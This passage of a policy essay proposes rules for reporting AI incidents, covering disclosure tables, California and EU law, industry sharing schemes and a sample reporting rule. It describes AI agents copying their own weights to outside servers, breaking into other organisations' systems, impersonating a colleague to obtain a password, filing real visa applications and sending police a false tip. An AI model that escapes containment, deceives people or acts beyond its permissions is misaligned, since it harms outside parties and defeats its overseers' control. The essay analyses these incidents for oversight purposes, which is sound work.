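Three of the five developers used contractors and two released a model that month, so neither detail identifies the developer on its own. Together they do, because the contractor rules out D and E and the release date rules out B and C, leaving only A.

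If the details are independent, the expected number of candidates is the number of possible reporters multiplied by the share that fits each detail. For the five developers, this is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two equally common details would leave 120,000 of half a million pilots. If each detail fits half the candidates, narrowing the field to one reporter takes about 19 details for half a million pilots and two or three for five developers.

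Rivals can work out who filed a report more easily than the public can, because each can rule itself out. Developer B needs only the detail about the contractor to know that the report came from A or C. If B wrongly guesses C, C gets the blame and may have to reveal information about its own tests to clear its name.

Removing a developer's name from a report may not hide who filed it. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers may identify a developer from the evaluations it ran. SafeOCS treats a location, a piece of equipment or a link between computer files as potentially identifying. Sources can sometimes stay anonymous, as when Transluce couldn't be sure whose agents had left the traces it found online. But a useful incident report contains much more information than those traces, so its source may be easier to identify.

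Totals can also reveal a single company's figure. If an intermediary announces that two developers had 14 escapes between them, the one that had nine can work out that the other had five. With three contributors, two would have to share their figures to work out the third's. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when too few companies contributed to it. With only five developers, an intermediary that followed this practice would have to withhold many of the interesting totals.

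An intermediary can make a report vaguer or delay it, but either change makes the warning less useful. It would often be better to circulate the lesson without the details of the incident. For example, "Remove working passwords from test environments" doesn't identify the company that filed the report. The intermediary can give the full report, including the company's name, to the few people who need it.

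### An incident report, field by field

Kolt and colleagues propose that governments receive everything, while other developers and independent experts receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. Incident reports sent to other developers would leave out the model's design, training, data and computing power. The proposal is a good start, but it doesn't deal separately with victims and the public, who need different parts of the report.

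The agent that found a password during a coding test copied a tenth of its weights to an outside server before a monitor stopped it. Suppose the server belonged to a university that knew nothing about the copying.

| Field | Sensitivity | Regulator | Rival developers | Victim | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the agent used a password and copied its weights | Usually low, but high if it includes a working attack | Full account | Enough to recognise the same behaviour | Everything the agent did to its systems | A short summary |
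| Failed safeguard: a live password and an open connection | High until fixed, then low | Full account | Full account, quickly | Whatever it needs to protect itself | The general lesson, after the fix |
| Model | Low if it is on sale, high if unreleased | Name and version | Usually unnecessary | Enough to trace the agent's activity | The name, if people are using the model |
| Training method | Very high | Whatever helps explain the cause | The cause in general terms | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
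| Logs | Very high | Access to the originals | Selected extracts | Entries about its own systems | Unnecessary |
| Affected party: the university | High for the university | Name | Usually unnecessary | Already has it once told | The name, if the university agrees or the public is at risk |

Rivals would benefit most from the description of the failed safeguard. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out that faults often carry over from one AI system to another, but that telling one developer does not alert the others. In this case, the description would let every developer search its test environments for live passwords the same day, without knowing which model had found one. It could also help an attacker, so rivals should get it before the public does.

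Training methods are harder to deal with because they can cause an incident. For example, a developer might have rewarded an agent for finishing tasks but never penalised it for using somebody else's password. The developer could explain this to rivals in one sentence, without revealing what data it used or how it calculated the reward. But the line between what to share and what to withhold won't always be clear, because techniques for making a model safe can also count as part of its capabilities, as Kolt and colleagues note.

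The logs record what the agent did at each step, so an investigator needs them. But they may also contain customers' data, working passwords and instructions for an attack. A regulator could read them at the developer's office and keep only what it needs, much as METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The university would need the entries about its own server immediately.

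The university may have good reasons to stay unnamed, especially while its server is still vulnerable. But a developer could use the university's privacy as an excuse to protect its own reputation, so it shouldn't decide alone whether to name the university. If the university wants publicity, the developer has no good reason to object once both have fixed their systems.

### What the AI laws keep secret

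California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. Officials may send them to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. These protections should largely satisfy a developer that fears exposing its training methods. They don't clearly stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy of a report, as happened to Comair.

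From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual summary of incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. The high reporting threshold could make this difficult, because if only one incident qualifies in a year, there is nothing to combine it with, and readers may already know about it from the news. The office could still publish the lesson from that incident, but the law doesn't set up a way to send rival developers a fuller account.

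Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect public security and trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. These rules limit the damage if somebody breaks into their computers. But deleting reports could make patterns harder to find, because an analyst may not recognise the importance of a 2026 report until something similar happens in 2029. The Commission could avoid this by making the search for patterns one of the purposes of collecting reports.

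Article 78 of the EU AI Act leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality doesn't justify keeping a dangerous fault from other developers. But the article doesn't require authorities to pass on every lesson, and it protects a company's reputation only indirectly.

### What the industry shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models.

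The forum includes all four developers whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so it could get a warning to the companies that most need it. But its exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it warned members about Irregular, the contractor whose tests led to break-ins by several developers' models. The forum also lacks some of what makes INPO effective, such as a shared insurer and plant reviews that executives must discuss.

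A second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed a more detailed system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

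Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Members would also keep prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions it had.

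Parts of the draft are better than the current laws. It makes intent irrelevant, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by saying that its agent thought it was in a simulation. It also covers near misses, which may be the most valuable reports. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, usually nobody publishes it.

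But members would get no formal legal protection for reporting. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security firms, which already exchange information about attackers, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would report an attack by its own agent when it could be sued over what it reports.

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who has filed a report to NASA as a pilot, criticises the SAFE draft in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* for having no public intermediary like NASA. SAFE would depend on participating organisations, with governments invited only as observers. The Linux Foundation says no single vendor would control its findings, but a group of companies could still share an interest in calling something too sensitive to publish.

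Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the affected company can review. Kolt and colleagues would instead share information only with developers that contribute some, to discourage free-riding. Both ideas could work if the intermediary published basic lessons for everyone and shared detailed reports only with contributors. A small company that had never had an incident would still learn to remove passwords from its tests.

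Justin Flores, a reader replying to Accascina, doubted that lawmakers would, after a summer of escapes, offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for its pilot to report, but SAFE would depend on companies to volunteer evidence. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record.

That record would have a large gap because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, although it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). If SAFE had existed in July with the same members, Hugging Face could have reported the break-in within four business days, and SAFE could have warned other members to check their systems. But SAFE would have had no report from OpenAI to match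 with Hugging Face's.

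## Drafting an early-signal duty for AI developers

The SAFE draft could not have produced reports from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because none of them had joined. A law could require all three to report, but its drafters would have to make several choices.

Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what kind of incident counts, how far a danger must develop before it is reportable, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what the recipient does with the report. A drafter would also need to set a reporting deadline and say which records developers must keep. GovAI makes seven recommendations, mostly about extending current laws to more events and making more use of each report.

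### What to report

The simplest trigger is a list of named events, such as an agent entering a system it has no permission to use. A list is as easy to check here as in aviation. But agents find routes that nobody expected, like the message board on OpenAI's package server, so a list may miss the most important event only months after it is written.

A duty to report events that could have caused harm can cover surprises. GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses, and the federal definition of a control near miss offers a possible wording. The weakness is that a developer could honestly misjudge the danger, as United could have at Dulles by deciding that its crew's mistake posed no further risk.

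Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases the reporting trigger on the developer's own safety argument. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" arguing, with evidence for each claim, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model can't help a technical user who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident. If such a user broke into a shop's website with the model's help, the developer would have to report it, even if the shop had agreed to the test and lost nothing.

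This trigger adapts to each model without a new law. It also gives developers a reason to make few claims and keep them vague, so someone outside the company would have to approve the document. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models but notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. As written, the proposal would not cover an escape by an unreleased model during a test.

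Another option is to require a report whenever a safeguard fails, as offshore operators must when a blowout preventer fails a test. For AI, this could mean reporting that a supposedly offline network has an internet connection. The developer could report the fault before any agent found it, and wouldn't have to guess what might have happened.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* recommends a standard format for near-miss reports that would also cover blocked attempts. Blocked attempts are useful early signals, but a large developer might have thousands of them. Quarterly counts would suit most of them better than individual reports, much as refineries count each time a relief valve has to open.

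Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which summarises Ortega's proposal, warns that a narrow definition of what to report misses events, a wide one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one takes staff time to apply. The best compromise seems to be a short list of reportable events, with a clause covering events the list doesn't anticipate, plus counts of blocked attempts.

The duty should also cover training, evaluation and internal use, as GovAI recommends, because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in those settings. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

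A drafter could borrow the federal definition of a control incident from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The definition covers development, evaluation and use, whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. The law should still exempt behaviour that a test deliberately provokes, as long as the behaviour stays inside the test.

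### When the deadline starts

An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that started at detection would have saved two weeks at most, while earlier detection could have saved two months.

Ortega would give developers 24 hours from discovery to report. This would let a government help contain an event still under way, but a developer may know little after one day. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would help, especially if the developer could correct honest mistakes without penalty, as chemical plants can in their reports to the CSB.

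If the reporting deadline starts only when a developer decides that an event is reportable, the developer can easily delay it. Starting it at every automatic alert would be too strict, because many alerts are false alarms. The law could instead require a person to review each serious alert within 72 hours. The deadline would then start once that person has seen the facts, even if no one has yet decided what they mean legally.

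Some events raise no alert, so developers would also need to search their records regularly. If Anthropic had searched every 30 days and reported any finding within three days, the Philadelphia police would have heard by about 20 August, provided the search found the tip.

### Who receives the reports

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run compulsory reporting systems, while agencies without enforcement powers usually run systems meant for learning. A regulator can have a reason not to ask for reports that might make it look bad.

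A single recipient would be cheaper and would see every report. But if it could also fine developers, their engineers would probably write less candidly. With two recipients, the law would have to define which events go to each. A neutral centre could receive every report and pass only specified facts about the most serious events to the regulator. Developers would then know in advance what the regulator would see.

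PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that officials at NIST's centre report informally to the White House, so the centre may not seem neutral enough for this job. A developer that fears the administration's export controls might hesitate to send the centre a frank account of its own mistakes.

Developers shouldn't be the only source of reports either. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. They found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Hugging Face and Epoch AI both noticed agents attacking their systems, so a centre that took reports only from developers could have missed useful evidence.

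The same problem with comparisons could arise if each AI developer wrote its own rules. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced one such framework in September and published six more incidents with it. Publishing the incidents was useful, but nobody could add OpenAI's count to another company's if the two used different definitions.

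### Records, protection and repairs

An AI agent may behave differently when investigators run it again, so its failure can be harder to reproduce than a broken valve's. Participants in a NIST workshop named this as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that federal agencies advise keeping a model's weights and its training or test environment for as long as investigators need them.

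GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which company was running the system. Developers could, for example, send agents' internet traffic through a gateway that adds an identifying code. This wouldn't help if an agent bypassed the gateway, so the logs would still matter.

GovAI recommends trialling legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. A regulator's promise alone may not be enough to protect them. The Justice Department said on 3 December that it would not act as a general regulator of AI but would still prosecute misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

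The White House task force has proposed some liability relief, which Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes as being for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. That would help a bank attacked by an AI agent more than it would help the agent's developer. Protecting developers would probably require a statute. The statute could keep the report itself out of lawsuits but let victims use logs and other evidence, so that a developer couldn't escape responsibility for harm by reporting it.

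Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers make an upfront payment and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. This gives them a reason to keep reporting, but if a developer reports nothing for a year, someone still has to decide whether it had been careful or was hiding something.

Developers shouldn't choose who investigates serious events. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and Dixon and Frase want a permanent agency to investigate significant incidents. Ortega would give a government agency extensive access to test the model, some access to its internal workings, and the relevant documents. Outside researchers had much less access at OpenAI, where they spent six days and studied a period the company chose.

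Private auditors could handle less serious cases. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify the results. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

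GovAI would also make developers plan repairs, have someone check that the repairs happen, and spread the lessons across the industry. Ortega would let the agency require every relevant developer to make the same improvement. That could quickly remove a shared fault, but a bad order would give all of them the same new problem.

A promise to fix a problem is weak evidence that the fix works. OpenAI's agents got online again within a day of the company restarting its July tests. After a fix, a developer should repeatedly rerun the task that caused the problem. If the agent got online in 5% of runs before the fix, the developer would need 59 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 5%.

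### Where the comparison with aviation and nuclear power weakens

Ortega argues that AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because the worst accident in any of them could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega concludes from this that the incident rules in those other fields are promising templates for AI. The comparison is a good reason to take AI incidents seriously, but it doesn't show that the same methods of reporting and analysis will work for AI.

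The NRC can rank a diesel generator failure because engineers agree on how it could lead to core damage. AI researchers have no such agreed model. They can describe how an agent might cause a disaster after escaping from a test, but they can't reliably estimate the probability of each step. A regulator could still rank events by which safeguards remained, as long as the ranking wasn't treated as an accident rate.

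AI also has no common measure of exposure like flights or reactor-years. Suppose one developer has 20 escapes in a million runs of ten minutes each, and another has 10 escapes in 20,000 runs of ten hours each. The second developer's rate is 25 times higher per run, but the first's is more than twice as high per hour, so a regulator could reasonably call either one more dangerous.

Reactors and airliners stay in service for decades, but developers may replace a model within months. If a model is in use for six months, a final report due after 90 days arrives halfway through that period. Lessons about that model's behavior may soon be out of date, but lessons about passwords, servers and monitors should last longer because developers are likely to test the next model with much of the same equipment.

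Finally, there are only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide who filed it. One company's bad quarter could also look like an industry trend. But the small number means that a regulator with a modest staff could visit every developer regularly, which would be impossible with airline pilots.

### A sample rule

The following rule combines these choices. The time limits are illustrative, since nobody has tested them on AI developers.

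| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers and the contractors that run tests for them |
| Named events | An agent enters a system or account outside its limits, copies model weights out of approved storage, or tampers with monitoring or logs. A safeguard meant to contain agents fails |
| Open clause | Any other event that one more failure would have turned into a named event |
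| Counts | Blocked attempts each quarter, with the number of runs and hours |
| Deadlines | 72 hours for a person to review a serious alert, then 72 hours for a first notice. A full report is due 30 days after the notice, and proof of repair after 90 |
| Recipients | A neutral centre for every report, and the regulator for named events. Affected outsiders hear no later than the centre |
| Records | Logs for at least 12 months, and the model and test environment until the investigation ends |
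| Protection | Nobody may use a timely report to fine or sue the developer, but other evidence remains available |

An invented near miss shows how the rule would apply. A developer is training an agent to repair software on a network that is supposed to be offline. The agent needs a missing file, so it emails the volunteer who maintains the software, pretending to be a colleague and asking for a password. The network's mail server has an internet connection that nobody knew about, but a spam filter holds the message and the volunteer never receives it.

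| Time | What happens | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 22:10 | The filter holds the email and raises an alert | Nobody outside the developer |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | An engineer reads the alert, stops the training run and preserves the records. The 72 hours for the first notice begin | The developer's safety team sees everything |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The developer files its first notice, 18 hours before the deadline | The centre sees the developer's name, the model, the agent's behaviour, the faulty connection and the filter that stopped the email. The regulator sees the name, date and failed safeguard |
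| The next Tuesday | An analyst finds an earlier report of a supposedly offline server at another developer, and sends a warning | Other developers see how to find the fault, without a name, model or date |
| 30 days after the notice | The developer files its full report | The centre sees the cause and can read the logs at the developer's office. The regulator sees the cause and the repair plan |
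| 90 days after the notice | The developer has closed the connection and rerun the task 60 times, with an outside auditor checking the results | The centre and regulator see the results. The public sees a short lesson about checking test networks |

No existing law would clearly require the developer to report this. Under the sample rule, it must report because a network meant to be offline had an internet connection. The engineer doesn't have to judge how much harm the email might have done, but she still has to ask how an email to an outside address got as far as the filter. If she only notes that the filter worked and closes the alert, the event may never be reported.

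### How many reports to expect

The number of reports depends mostly on how often agents exceed their limits, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found enormously different rates. The institute ran its test with some safeguards off, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating the result as a failure rate for commercial AI.

Suppose five developers each carry out a million agent runs a year. Suppose also that an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, spends half an hour reading each report, and spends eight more hours on one report in ten.

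| Trigger | Assumed rate | Reports a year | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: break-ins at other organisations | 1 in 47,000 runs, as in Anthropic's review | About 106 | Less than one |
| Broad: any unauthorised action | 1 in 1,000 runs, a guess | 5,000 | About 4 |
| Broad, at the British test's rate | 1 in 12 runs | About 410,000 | About 333 |

The sample rule falls between the narrow and broad triggers. A small centre could handle even the middle estimate, but the British rate would overwhelm it. Developers should therefore file one report for each cause, rather than one for each agent or action. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, would then have led to one long report instead of 700 short ones.

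The estimate for the narrow trigger may be too low, because it includes only break-ins that Anthropic found. The regulator should begin with a trial period and adjust the open clause once it knows how many reports arrive.

### Objections to the duty

The regulator can probably prevent overload, mostly by keeping routine events out of full review, as with the reports to NASA and the NRC. Quarterly counts and one report per cause would keep out many of these events. But if a new model suddenly produced thousands of different failures, the centre might be overwhelmed just when the reports mattered most.

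Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer could meet every deadline with reports from which its lawyers had removed anything useful. A short form, interviews with the engineers involved, and tests of the repair would help. An inspector can check whether a server is still connected to the internet without relying on the form, although no law can make a company think hard about why the server was connected.

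The most serious objection is that developers might stop looking for problems. The law can require monitoring and regular searches, and an auditor can check whether they work. The federal practices suggest placing decoys, called "canaries", in test environments to reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. An auditor could also stage 20 escapes without warning. If the developer reported only 12, it would probably be missing a large share of similar real escapes.

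According to Reuters, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so they may soon have people who could run these checks. But auditors can stage only the kinds of escape they have thought of, so a developer could pass every check and still miss a new kind.

The burden could be large relative to a small developer's revenue. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. These thresholds would spare start-ups but also leave out some dangerous events. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

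A lighter duty for smaller companies would be fairer than a complete exemption. They could be required to report only serious events that affected outsiders, using a one-page form. The duty still wouldn't cover someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Reports from victims might reveal some incidents involving these users, but nobody has a good way to get early signals from people who don't want to report them.

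The risk of leaks also can't be fully removed. A centre that collected details of every developer's unfixed weaknesses would attract hackers, foreign governments and perhaps escaped AI agents. To reduce what could leak, it could leave raw logs with the developers and delete attack instructions once every developer had fixed the weakness. But it would still need to hold details of the most dangerous weaknesses until developers had fixed them, and to keep enough detail afterwards to recognise the same failure if it happened again.
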